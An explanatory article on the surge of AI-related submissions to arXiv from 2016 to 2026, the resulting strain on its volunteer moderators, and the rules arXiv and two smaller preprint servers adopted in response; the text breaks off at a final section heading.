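# The growth of AI papers on arXiv and the strain on its operations

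## What arXiv is and how fast its AI categories have grown

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository of preprints, research papers that their authors make public before, or without, peer review. It covers physics, mathematics, computer science and five smaller fields, and holds more than three million papers. Nobody pays to post there or to read.

arXiv grew out of an email list for sharing new string theory papers. In the 1980s, the leading physics institutes sent each other copies of their new papers by post. Later Joanne Cohn, a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study, emailed new string theory papers to a list of colleagues, and the list became unwieldy. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalled in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that in the summer of 1991 somebody at the Aspen Center for Physics suggested automating it. Paul Ginsparg,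 then at Los Alamos, had written the scripts by the next day. arXiv was later hosted by Cornell University for decades, until it became an independent non-profit in July 2026.

An author files each paper under one primary category and may cross-list it in others. arXiv had 153 categories in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. Machine learning goes in cs.LG, and work on computation and language in cs.CL. In arXiv's guide to *Computer Science*, the artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, covers the parts of AI that have no category of their own. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is in scope and of scholarly interest but do not peer-review it. arXiv announces new papers five days a week. Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives by 14:00 on a Monday normally appears at 20:00 the same day.

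Machine learning researchers post to arXiv first because conferences and journals take months to review a paper, and a method can be out of date by then. arXiv also dates every version, which helps settle who had a result first. AI safety researchers, who often work in the same departments and companies, also post there first. For example, the first entry in the cs.AI listing *Authors and titles for July 2026* is a paper on alignment.

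### The growth in numbers

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Kat Boboris of arXiv published these counts on 1 October 2026; Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the last of them a record.

The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. From 2016 to 2024, submissions grew by a factor of 2.08, or about 10% a year (the eighth root of 2.08 is 1.096). At that rate they double roughly every seven and a half years. From 2024 to 2026, they grew by a factor of 1.96, or 40% a year (the square root of 1.96 is 1.40), which gives a doubling time of about two years.

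The 40% is an average over two quite different years, with most of the acceleration in the second. This breakdown relies on a count of about 26,000 for September 2025, which Ginsparg gave to the ethnographer Ranjit Singh and Singh (2025) published in an essay for the research institute Data & Society.

| Month | Submissions | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
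| September 2024 | 20,569 | about 10% |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | about 26% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | about 55% |

Submissions vary considerably with the academic calendar, so monthly counts are best compared with the same month in other years. October 2023, with 20,710 submissions, was busier than September 2024. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although a limit on papers per person had just come into force. That was 4% more than in September. But computer science submissions rose by 7% from September to October in 2025 and by 27% in 2022, so the 4% rise does not show that growth sped up again.

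arXiv itself did not expect this pace. In 2022 Ginsparg predicted that the collection would need another four and a half years to reach three million papers. It took four, as arXiv noted in a post that the Open Access Tracking Project (2026) excerpted.

### The AI categories

Computer science has grown faster than arXiv as a whole. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2022* lists 70,084 new computer science papers, and its *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823, a rise of 95% in three years, or about 25% a year. Another 15,395 papers were cross-listed from other fields in 2025. The field's share of arXiv's new papers rose from about a third in 2021 to nearly half in September 2025, when there were 12,840 new computer science papers.

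Within computer science, cs.AI stands out for its growth. Submissions to it rose more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026, as Avasthi (2026) noted in a critique of the new limit. At that rate, submissions double about every nine months.

Some press reports misapplied the sixfold figure. Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, gave it for all of computer science, but arXiv's totals show that this cannot be right. Submissions across all fields rose by 19,794 between the two Septembers. Sixfold growth adds five times the starting number, so unless other fields shrank, computer science would have had to start from fewer than 4,000 papers a month in September 2024. The field had already received more than 4,600 papers in January 2022, its slowest month that year.

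The public listings for cs.AI have grown much less than sixfold. *Authors and titles for January 2025* (2025) had 2,534 entries, and *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025) had 4,912. *Authors and titles for 2026* had reached 19,667 by about 10 May 2026, or roughly 4,500 a month, and July had 4,580, perhaps without its last few days. Monthly entries therefore nearly doubled during 2025 and then stayed level for months. Some of the gap between this growth and the sixfold figure may be due to timing, since all of these months are before September 2026. The rest is probably because the listings include cross-lists, which can grow more slowly than papers filed directly in cs.AI, and omit papers that moderators rejected, moved elsewhere or had not yet released.

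Growth in machine learning itself has been steadier still. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist who blogs as paulgp, counted new postings by field. Machine learning, where he had expected the biggest jump, grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. Growth did speed up in economics, from 14% to 19% a year, and in statistics, from 9% to 14%. His count was out by early June 2026, so it predates the September record. Like the listings, it shows that until the middle of 2026 the number of papers readers could see was growing much more slowly than the September totals suggest.

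### How the counts mislead

Adding up categories counts many papers more than once. The first paper in the 2026 cs.AI listing also appears under cs.CL, so a sum of the two categories includes it twice. A sum of all the computer science categories would far exceed the number of papers. The yearly statistics for computer science avoid this by counting cross-lists separately, but the monthly listings mix them in with the other papers. The 10,471 computer science entries in *Authors and titles for January 2026* include papers whose primary category is in electrical engineering.

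A second difficulty is that arXiv receives more papers than it announces, and it is not always clear which of the two a figure counts. The gap is widening, since rejections and held papers have both increased, held papers faster, according to *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (CERN Courier, 2026). The running total in arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026) cannot have included rejected papers on 12 March 2026, although arXiv describes the chart as a count of new submissions received. The total that day was 2,980,812, and adding the 2,431 papers that arXiv had imported from elsewhere gives exactly the 2,983,243 papers then available to read. The September 2026 figure may include papers that arXiv later turned away, because it came out on 1 October, before moderators could have ruled on everything that arrived in the last days of the month. If so, it overstates the doubling somewhat.

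It is easy to miscount arXiv papers by searching on the wrong date. By default, arXiv's search form dates a paper by its most recent version, so a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 counts as a paper from December 2025. In February 2026 Peter Woit of Columbia University wondered on his blog whether AI agents had begun to flood hep-th, arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics. A few searches on the site seemed to show that the number of papers had nearly doubled in a year, but he then had to add a correction about the dates at the top of the post, *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026).

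| hep-th papers dated | By latest version | By original submission |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 780 | 815 |
| December 2025 | 1,192 | 855 |
| 1 January to 1 February 2025 | 659 | 544 |
| 1 January to 1 February 2026 | 1,137 | 617 |
| 1 to 15 February 2025 | 333 | 276 |
| 1 to 15 February 2026 | 581 | 311 |

The increases are 53%, 73% and 74% when papers are dated by latest version, but 5%, 13% and 13% when they are dated by original submission. A reader, Jerry Ling, pointed out the error, and his colleague Philip Chang had an AI coding agent redo the work. In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang reported that the agent first reproduced Woit's numbers, except one that was off by two, and that the doubling largely disappeared once it searched by original submission date. Chang ran the same comparison on cs.AI and found the distortion easier to see there.

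This error always produces an apparent surge in the most recent months. Each paper is counted only in the month of its latest version, so it moves to a later month when its author revises it. The most recent months include many papers that will move again after further revisions. Another reader of Woit's blog simulated a steady flow of papers with ordinary revisions and still got a jump at the end. Goldsmith-Pinkham warned of the same error in his post. arXiv's own monthly totals don't have this problem because they count only new submissions.

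The part of Woit's finding that remained was a rise of about 13% in early 2026, in a field whose numbers had barely changed for years. He thought the rise was probably real but too small to be sure of yet.

### Why the volume rose

For most of the past decade, the growth of AI as a field is enough to explain the growth of arXiv's AI categories. Computer science was expanding long before chatbots could write papers. Language models then became a subject of research before they had much visible effect on how fast people worked. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed the records of nearly all arXiv papers from the past 20 years, along with the full text of about 70,000. More than 40% of the computer science papers in his sample mentioned language models or something closely related. In cs.CL, abstracts became more alike as soon as ChatGPT launched, which he attributed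 to the whole field turning to the same topic. cs.AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, and no other large category had grown nearly as much.

Brand also looked for signs that individual researchers were producing more, and found few. Papers per active author grew smoothly, with no jump after late 2022. People who had posted before 2020 did put their names on more papers, but as part of larger teams. When he split the credit for each paper among its authors, their output was flat. These findings fit a field that is attracting people and money, and are hard to reconcile with the idea that tools are making each researcher much faster.

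arXiv has described something different since. According to Boboris, repositories in general are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author per month. The two accounts may both be right. Brand wrote in June 2026, before the September record, and he worked from papers that arXiv had accepted, whereas a person who sends in six weak papers and has five rejected adds six to the submissions and one to the archive. The timing also counts against new researchers as the main cause of the latest jump. A field can attract a great many people, but its workforce is unlikely to grow by half in one year, and submissions did.

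That leaves AI tools, which can raise the numbers in two ways. They speed up honest work by writing code, sifting data or drafting text for someone who has a result to report. They also let a person with no result produce something that looks like a paper. Ginsparg told Singh that he and his son tried this on a hiking trail. They asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe, though they had no theory, and in under five minutes it generated an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

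The evidence that arXiv receives many such papers is mostly indirect, but it comes from several sources. arXiv's rejection rates were low and stable for years but have climbed since 2023. In late 2025 Ginsparg attributed the surge mainly to new submitters rather than to established authors changing their habits. A year later Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors was submitting a large number of low-quality papers. In a comment on Woit's post, the physicist Kevin Zhou wrote that he skims every paper in his small corner of particle physics, and that obviously AI-generated ones went from one a month to one a week during 2025, before he stopped keeping track in 2026.

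No published count separates these papers from good work that AI made faster, and producing one would be difficult because the same tools polish the English of both. The figures support only a rough division by period. More research, much of it on AI, is enough to explain growth of about 10% a year up to 2024. It is almost certainly not enough to explain the jump of 55% in the year to September 2026, and the rise in rejections suggests that a good part of that jump is poor work.

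Submissions to journals are rising too, so the cause is probably not specific to arXiv. Many journals receive manuscripts through software called ScholarOne. Josh Dahl, who runs it for its owner, Silverchair, used the company's own data in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) to report that its journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Submissions rose most, by 81%, at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Low-effort papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them would produce that pattern, but so would honest growth in new fields and countries, and Dahl wrote that he could not tell from the data which mattered more. Small journals also start with so few submissions that a handful of extra papers is a large percentage increase.

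arXiv's public account of its own growth has changed along with the numbers. In the *Annual Report 2023*, Greg Morrisett, then dean of Cornell Tech, wrote of "the explosive growth of machine learning and AI submissions". AI was the topic of the papers, and the problem was how to build systems large enough to handle them. By the end of October 2025 AI had become a way of writing them. arXiv then said that generative AI had "added to this flood" by making papers fast and easy to write, above all papers without new results, in a statement that HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* (2025) quoted. The flood, in that version, had started without it. In October 2026 Boboris named advanced AI tools as one of the forces driving the increase, and went further. Before AI, she wrote, there was a practical limit to how many independent papers one person could produce, and moderators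 could restrain the few who went well beyond it. She no longer took that limit for granted.

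## How papers are moderated and where the process backs up

arXiv built its checks on the expectation that most papers are acceptable. Software, a small paid staff and volunteer moderators look over the submissions, and a paper goes out with the next announcement unless one of these checks turns up a problem.

### From upload to announcement

After an author submits a paper, arXiv's software analyses it, usually within a short time. If a problem needs a person's attention, the paper goes on hold. Otherwise it joins the queue for the next announcement, as arXiv explains in *Submission Status*. Further checks follow while it waits, and any of them can still put it on hold.

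Some holds are technical. For example, arXiv does not accept scans. It also advises authors, on its support page *Why is my submission on Hold?*, to check for broken references, leftover line numbers and PDFs whose text a computer cannot read. Other holds begin when a quality-assurance tool flags a suspect paper for someone to examine.

Moderators check the list of new papers in their category every day, and most categories have several moderators who share the work. A moderator who finds a paper acceptable does nothing, and arXiv posts it. In *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv estimates that a typical day may involve 10 papers and take about 10 minutes.

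Moderators do not review papers, which would take longer than a minute. They judge only a paper's category and its likely interest to researchers, and they send the author no comments. Greg Morrisett, now a member of arXiv's board, told the physics foundation FQxI in the interview *ArXiv Grows Up* that he wants the press in particular to understand this, because a paper's appearance on arXiv can make it look official.

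A one-minute check is workable because moderators trust known authors. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in November 2026 that if an established author's earlier papers caused no problems, the next one usually passes. Newcomers face more scrutiny, but for most papers a moderator needs only the title and abstract, and often recognises the names. arXiv's first users were professional researchers, who risked their reputations if they posted something bad.

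A moderator with doubts can move a paper to another category, put it on hold or reject it. Papers moved to arXiv's "general" categories, which collect a good deal of dubious work, are effectively sidelined, as Scientific American pointed out in *ArXiv.org Reaches a Milestone and a Reckoning*. Papers go on hold because they may be in the wrong category, out of scope or of very poor quality, or contain something odd that needs checking. arXiv can then reject a paper for lack of originality or significance, plagiarism or careless preparation. It may also reject course projects and research proposals.

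An author who disagrees with a decision can appeal under the rules in *Appealing a moderation decision*. The author writes to arXiv's staff through the support portal, attaches the rejected paper and argues for it. The staff give the appeal a ticket number and pass it to appellate moderators, who fit it in around their daily moderation and their jobs. They settle most appeals within two weeks. Their decision is final, and arXiv gives no detailed reasons for it. The chair of the relevant editorial committee will look into complaints about procedure but is very unlikely to overrule a moderator on a paper's content.

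### The load on moderators

arXiv had 205 moderators at the end of 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*, and received 208,493 submissions that year. That is about 85 a month for each moderator. arXiv's public list of moderators now has 259 names, counting only once the seven people who serve in more than one field. The list is undated, so the true figure for autumn 2026 may be slightly different.

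| | 2023, monthly average | October 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 17,374 | 20,710 | 40,363 |
| Moderators | 205 | 205 | about 259 |
| Submissions per moderator | 85 | 101 | about 156 |
| Support tickets | 2,500 | just over 3,000 | almost 9,000 |
| Tickets per 100 submissions | 14 | 14 | 22 |

The load rose again in October 2026, to about 163 submissions per moderator, 61% more than in October 2023. arXiv has kept recruiting moderators, but at roughly the same pace as before. Seventeen volunteers joined in 2023, and the team has since grown by about 19 a year. arXiv would need about 475 moderators to bring the load back to 85 submissions each in a month like September 2026.

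These averages hide differences between fields. Computer science has 38% of the moderators (98 of 259) but nearly half of arXiv's new papers. The averages also leave out papers cross-listed from other categories, which moderators may have to look at too. In 2023, staff handled between 690 and 1,035 new submissions for each day's announcement, plus 450 to 1,000 revised versions, cross-lists and other changes. In September 2026, arXiv received about 1,800 new submissions for every weekday.

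Support tickets have grown faster than submissions. At the 2023 ratio of tickets to submissions, September 2026 would have produced about 5,800 tickets, but the actual number was about 50% higher. The two counts may not cover the same things, because the annual report gives the number of help tickets the support team managed, whereas Boboris counted tickets for staff and moderators together. If the earlier figure left out tickets that went to moderators, the rise in tickets per paper is smaller than it looks.

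### Why the work grows faster than the number of papers

At a minute each, 156 papers would take a moderator just over two and a half hours a month. Many volunteers could probably manage that, but some papers take longer, and those cause the strain.

A moderator only needs to glance at a good paper from a known author, but a doubtful one goes on hold and somebody has to read it. Staff may also have to write to the author, and the author may appeal a rejection, which takes an appellate moderator's time. If, for example, an ordinary paper takes one minute and a held one takes 15, then 100 papers take 170 minutes when 5 are held and 240 minutes when 10 are held. If the number of papers also doubles, the total work is 2.8 times what it was.

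Those numbers are invented, but the share of papers going on hold seems to be rising, since holds have climbed faster than rejections. Held papers are often rejected, according to CERN Courier (2026), and Sigurðsson told the magazine that such cases put a major strain on staff and volunteers. A shortage of moderators makes this worse. In 2023, arXiv noticed that holds become more frequent and last longer when there are more papers per moderator.

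Rejection rates have climbed since 2023, according to a graph running to September 2025 that Ginsparg gave to Singh (2025). Singh calls the rise sharp but gives no percentage in his text, so the graph is better evidence of when the rise began than of its size. Stricter moderation can also raise rejection rates, but arXiv did not tighten its rules for computer science until 31 October 2025, after the period in the graph.

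Ginsparg's explanation is that bad papers have become harder to recognise. Moderators used to rely on what he calls the "one look approximation to peer review". They could usually spot an outsider's paper at once, for instance because it claimed that Einstein was wrong without discussing any of the work on the question. A paper written by a language model can have a reasonable abstract, a full list of references and paragraphs that each make sense. Moderators who once skimmed 10 to 15 abstracts a day now have to read much further to find that steps in the argument are missing, or that the conclusion never returns to the grand claims of the introduction. Ginsparg also suspects that reviewers unconsciously treat good prose as a sign of good work, which would now mislead them.

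Correct papers can be hard to moderate too. Sigurðsson expects AI to bring many papers that are correct but that nobody cares about. To reject one, a moderator has to judge what the field finds interesting, and the author can easily dispute that judgment.

Trusting known authors helps little here, because Ginsparg traced the surge mainly to new submitters, whose papers need a closer look. Some of these submitters are sincere but have had too much encouragement from a chatbot. Others are padding their CVs with surveys that have no content, or with papers that cite one another.

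By October 2026 Dietterich was emphasizing the few authors who submit many poor papers. In a statement that Gault (2026) published, he said they take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Neither he nor Ginsparg gave numbers for newcomers or for these prolific authors. The two groups may overlap, since a newcomer can use a chatbot to produce many papers, but they call for different remedies. arXiv has now adopted one for each, checking who newcomers are before they post and limiting how much anyone can submit.

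### How long papers wait

Dietterich added that good papers can be delayed by days or weeks as a result. arXiv says on one support page that most holds end within 48 hours, and on another that the process may take several days. All of this can be true if most holds are short and a few are very long.

In July 2026, an arXiv author whose own paper was on hold tried to measure the delays. arXiv shows when a paper was submitted but not when it was announced, so the author collected old announcement pages saved by the Internet Archive, one set every three months from January 2015 to April 2026, and used arXiv's own pages for the most recent 90 days. Matching these with the submission dates gave delays, in working days, for 63,847 papers.

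An analysis of arXiv delays found no sustained overall increase since 2015, contrary to the expectation that a surge in AI-written papers had slowed everything down. Delays differed much more between categories than over time.

| Category | Papers in sample | Mean delay (working days) | Median | 90% waited no longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mathematics (math.GM) | 35 | 6.8 | 4 | 13.2 |
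| Computers and society (cs.CY) | 1,764 | 6.0 | 2 | 21 |
| Computation and language (cs.CL) | 481 | 2.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 7,290 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 803 | 1.7 | 1 | 2 |
| High-energy physics theory (hep-th) | 3,067 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The stuck paper belonged in cs.CY, where one paper in ten waited about a month or more. The author guessed that many people who write for such categories don't know arXiv's subject list well and file their papers in the wrong place, so moderators have to move them. General mathematics and general physics, which also receive moved papers, were slow as well.

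In the main AI categories the typical paper came out on the next working day, but the averages imply that a minority took much longer. Half of the cs.AI papers waited no more than one day and 90% no more than two. For the mean to reach 2.0, the slowest tenth must have waited more than seven working days on average. In cs.CL the same calculation gives about ten days. These averages could come from a few papers delayed for months or from many delayed for a week or two. arXiv eventually accepted all of these papers, so Dietterich's "days or weeks" is plausible for a small share of authors.

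The finding that delays have not grown is less certain. The sample includes only papers that arXiv announced, not those it rejected or was still holding, which probably take moderators the most time. The analysis also tracked delays over time only for arXiv as a whole, so unchanged delays in physics and mathematics could hide a slowdown in the AI categories. The sample had nine times as many papers from cs.AI as from cs.LG, and only a handful from some small categories. It also ended in early July 2026, before the record months of September and October, while Dietterich was speaking in October.

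Even a short wait can matter to researchers racing to announce a result first. A paper put on hold keeps its original submission date, which gives its author some protection in a priority dispute. But arXiv assigns the permanent identifier only when it announces the paper, and does not backdate the identifier, according to *Availability of submissions*. Until then nobody can find the paper on arXiv, and a competitor who submitted later may already have a paper online.

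## The rules arXiv has added to limit submissions

Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv introduced four rules to reduce the amount of doubtful material that reaches its moderators. Two of them, the rule on review articles and the ban for unchecked AI output, officially only enforce older policies more strictly. Moderators used to judge many of these cases themselves, but the new rules mostly rely on things that are quicker to check, such as a letter of acceptance or a count of papers.

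### Peer review for surveys and position papers

Since 31 October 2025, anyone posting a review article or position paper in computer science has had to prove that a journal or conference accepted it after peer review. A review article, or survey, summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject papers submitted without this proof.

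arXiv never officially accepted review articles or position papers. Its *Policies for specific content types* lists research articles, theses, books, lecture notes and several other formats, but not these two. Moderators let some in anyway, usually because the author was well known and the paper was of interest to researchers. That worked while such papers were rare. By autumn 2025 arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and it told authors that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", in a statement quoted by 404 Media. A survey doesn't need new results, so a language model can write a passable one. A moderator has to know the field well to see when a survey adds nothing, and the rule leaves that judgment to referees outside arXiv.

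The rule therefore depends on the referees. Some journals will publish almost anything for a fee, so moderators still have to know which acceptances reflect real peer review. Authors can also avoid the rule by adding a small experiment to a survey and calling it a research article. The rule applies only to computer science, but arXiv has said that other fields may adopt it if they see a similar rise.

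The rule matters a good deal for AI safety and AI policy, where much of the writing consists of arguments about risk, research agendas, proposals for regulation and surveys of methods. In arXiv's computer science categories, most of these count as position papers or reviews, so they must now be accepted by a journal or conference first, which takes months. A think tank report that never goes through peer review cannot be posted in these categories unless a moderator accepts it as research.

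According to The Decoder, the rules make an exception for regular research papers on the social impact of technology. A study of how chatbots affect hiring would qualify, but an essay arguing that governments should license powerful AI models would not. Many policy papers combine research and argument, for example by collecting data on AI accidents and ending with recommendations, and moderators still have to decide those case by case. Such papers often belong in cs.CY, the category for computers and society, where long waits were already more common than in the main AI categories.

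### Endorsement for new submitters

The second rule, in force since 21 January 2026, requires first-time submitters to have an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. Previously, newcomers with an email address from a university or research institute could post without an endorsement. People who have already posted in the same section of arXiv are exempt, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported.

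Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said arXiv added the rule because fraudulent submissions were increasing, a large fraction of them AI-generated. He mainly wanted to discourage very junior, unskilled people from "sending some rubbish to arXiv". That aim fits Ginsparg's view in late 2025 that most of the surge came from new submitters. The rule is the only one of the first three that stops a paper before it reaches a moderator.

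An endorsement lets a person submit to a section but doesn't screen what they send later. Anyone who gained access to a section with a university email address during the surge of 2023 to 2025 keeps it. A paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, needs only a few established accounts, or a few authors willing to endorse strangers, to get around this. The requirement is more certain to hinder honest outsiders, because a capable researcher without academic contacts has to persuade a stranger to vouch for them, and the stranger gains nothing by agreeing.

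Submissions kept growing after the rule took effect. Two months later, in March 2026, they passed 30,000 a month for the first time, and in September they reached 40,363. Newcomers may have been a smaller part of the surge by then, or most of them may have found endorsers easily. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, if either is, or whether submissions would have grown faster without the rule.

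### A one-year ban for unchecked AI output

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit AI output without checking it. They are banned for one year, and after that arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the text. Dietterich's post, which 404 Media quoted, gave two examples of such evidence: references to papers that do not exist, and a chatbot's remarks to the author, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary.

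arXiv allows authors to use AI if they report any significant use, and it holds them responsible for whatever the AI wrote. A paper drafted largely by a language model does not break these rules if its authors report this and check the paper properly. Some headlines wrongly said that arXiv would ban people for submitting AI-generated work.

arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can file complaints about papers that got through. A moderator then documents the problem and the chair of the section has to confirm it before the ban takes effect, according to comments by Dietterich that techyes reproduced. Authors can appeal. The peer-review requirement afterwards is less absolute than Dietterich's post suggested. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that a suspended author can ask for reinstatement, that arXiv demands peer-reviewed work in a number of cases, and that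 it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

A paper's authors normally all share responsibility for it, which could have absurd results in particle physics, where some papers have thousands of authors. When a member of a large collaboration posts a paper without permission, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and discipline that person, and may also suspend them. Some submitters have named a collaboration as an author without telling it. arXiv treats adding authors without their knowledge as serious misconduct and would generally report it to the institutions involved.

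The main doubt is whether arXiv can apply the ban often enough. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed to a study by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, including Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Based on the study's estimates, Richardson said that thousands of papers with such references will appear on arXiv every year. Even 2,000 a year would mean almost 40 cases a week, each needing a moderator, a section chair and perhaps an appeal. He argued that if arXiv pursued only a few of them, careless authors would have little reason to change.

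Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, was more favourable. She said that the field has many rules but few ways of enforcing them, and that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills. It may not stop them, since a competent mill can delete a chatbot's remarks and use software to check that its references exist. The ban will mostly catch careless authors, and it does nothing about worthless papers with accurate references. Sigurðsson acknowledged part of this problem, saying that detection tools are useful only for a short time because AI improves and users react to whatever arXiv does.

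### The limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions per calendar month across all categories. Submitters may also have no more than three active submissions, meaning papers that arXiv has not yet announced or rejected. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out that the limit on active submissions dates from 2024. Boboris called the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

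Before October, individual moderators decided when to limit a very prolific submitter, according to Gault. arXiv can still ask a particular author to submit fewer than two papers a month.

The details mostly follow from the aim of saving moderators' time:

- A rejected paper counts, because a moderator had to deal with it.
- A paper that its submitter deletes before announcement does not count.
- A paper still on hold at the end of the month does not count towards the next month's two.
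- Only the person who uploads a paper uses up a slot, and co-authors keep theirs.

arXiv gives no extra allowance for conference deadlines and advises authors to plan ahead. Revised versions do not count as new submissions. Peter Coles, a cosmologist who blogs as telescoper (2026), had not been able to tell this from the announcement. arXiv limits revisions separately, to one a week after the fifth version.

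The cap targets the small group of authors who, according to Dietterich, send large numbers of poor papers. arXiv also complained of "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several. The cap makes slicing less attractive because each slice uses up a slot. Enforcing it takes almost no work, since software can count uploads and nobody has to prove that a paper is bad. But the cap also restricts people who write many good papers, because it applies regardless of quality.

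The exemption for deleted papers lets an honest author correct a mistake without losing a slot, but it may also be a weakness. An author who expects a paper on hold to be rejected could apparently delete it and submit another, even though a moderator would already have spent time on the first.

### Submissions since the cap

In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education. The cap doesn't limit the number of submitters, so 21,076 people could have reached that total without breaking the rule by submitting two papers each. Co-authors can also divide the uploads among themselves. Five co-authors with ten papers ready can post all ten in the same month if each uploads two.

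Even for one person working alone, the cap often delays papers rather than preventing them. Someone who finishes six papers in October and none in November or December can post two each month, and the three-month total is unchanged. The cap reduces the total over time only if a submitter keeps producing more than 24 papers a year and has no co-author to upload the rest, or if it discourages people from writing or submitting weak papers.

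October's figure might have been higher without the cap, but one month of data is too little to tell. The rise from September was smaller than the rise in computer science alone in some earlier autumns, but autumn increases vary too much for this to be good evidence that the cap had an effect. Authors also had no time to adjust their plans, because the cap took effect the day arXiv announced it.

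The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether the cap works. arXiv wants to save moderators' time, and a few hundred bad papers can take more of it than several thousand ordinary ones. Moderators could have had an easier month in October, despite the record, if the cap kept out some of the worst submissions while more people sent in sound work. The number of support tickets, which was almost 9,000 in September, would be a better measure. A clear fall in tickets while submissions held steady would suggest that the cap was helping.

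### The dispute over the cap

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to the reasoning behind the cap more than to the number. She argues that arXiv has let the hours its volunteers have available set the pace of science. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days, so the fastest researchers will reach the cap first. Avasthi considers such work human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results.

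She also thinks the cap punishes the wrong people. If a small share of authors causes the trouble, she argues, arXiv should act against them, but the cap applies to everyone, including researchers in fields that have grown much less than cs.AI. She says it will hurt a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline, while a paper mill can avoid it by rotating its submitters. Coles also expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different members upload, although he thought arXiv's reason for acting was very clear.

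These objections partly weaken each other. If a mill can easily divide its uploads among several people, so can a laboratory, and one with three finished papers only needs a second author to post the third. arXiv tells co-authors to coordinate who submits. A mill may find this harder than a laboratory does, because any new account now needs an endorsement. The cap mainly constrains people who work alone and produce a lot, and it treats those who submit large numbers of poor papers the same as the fast, AI-assisted researchers Avasthi wants to protect.

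arXiv defends the cap as fair to everyone else. Moderators have a fixed amount of time, and Dietterich called it unfair that a few authors' poor papers hold up everyone else's. Boboris likewise wrote that the policy is meant to distribute the moderators' work fairly. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the cap slows science down, since long queues slow it down too, and for people who did nothing to cause them. It does not explain why the limit should be two rather than, say, four. arXiv has not published how many people were sending three or more papers a month or how many of those papers it rejected, which are the figures that would show whether two is about right.

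Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there are explanations for their output. High numbers alone are poor evidence of misconduct, because one person may upload papers for a whole research group. Under the cap, that person can have colleagues upload some of the papers, with some inconvenience.

Avasthi's other criticisms are harder to answer. Because a rejected paper uses up a slot, authors have a reason to hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down, such as a negative result or a small finding that could help another laboratory. She argues that preprint servers exist to share this kind of work, and that arXiv is taking over the journals' role by asking for polished papers. arXiv was already asking for complete final drafts well before the cap, but authors who misjudge what it will accept now lose a slot. She also noted that arXiv has promised to monitor and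 adjust the cap but has given no criteria for lifting it. She would replace the cap with automated checks, and give faster treatment to papers that link their claims to data, code and a record of how the work was done.

### How two smaller servers responded

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, limited submissions by topic rather than by number. In November 2025 it stopped accepting new papers about AI models and theories of AI's future, but it still considered empirical research on AI in society case by case. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), explained that the pause lasted about three months and gave moderators some relief while a committee wrote a policy on AI. That policy is stricter than arXiv's and forbids authors to use AI-generated text word for word, even if they disclose it.

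SocArXiv could do this because technical AI research was never central to its purpose. arXiv could not, because computer science makes up nearly half of its new papers and much of that is about AI. SocArXiv is also much smaller. It accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, about as many as arXiv received every two or three days in October 2026. SocArXiv kept growing despite the pause. In the 30 days to 16 February 2026, around the end of the pause, it accepted 355 new papers, 37% above its 2025 rate.

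engrXiv, a server for engineering, has relied on moderators to reject more. Its submissions rose from about 60 a month to nearly 200, many from supposed independent researchers who may not be real people, according to engrXiv (2025). By mid-2025 AI tools could write engineering papers good enough to survive a quick glance. Moderators became stricter and now decline roughly half of what arrives, as engrXiv's *Call for Volunteer Moderators* (2026) reported. This avoids penalising productive authors, but somebody has to read each paper closely enough to turn it down. At arXiv's size, rejecting half would have meant about 21,000 rejections in October alone. Even at about 200 papers a month, engrXiv needed more volunteers.

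## The move to the cloud and who pays for it

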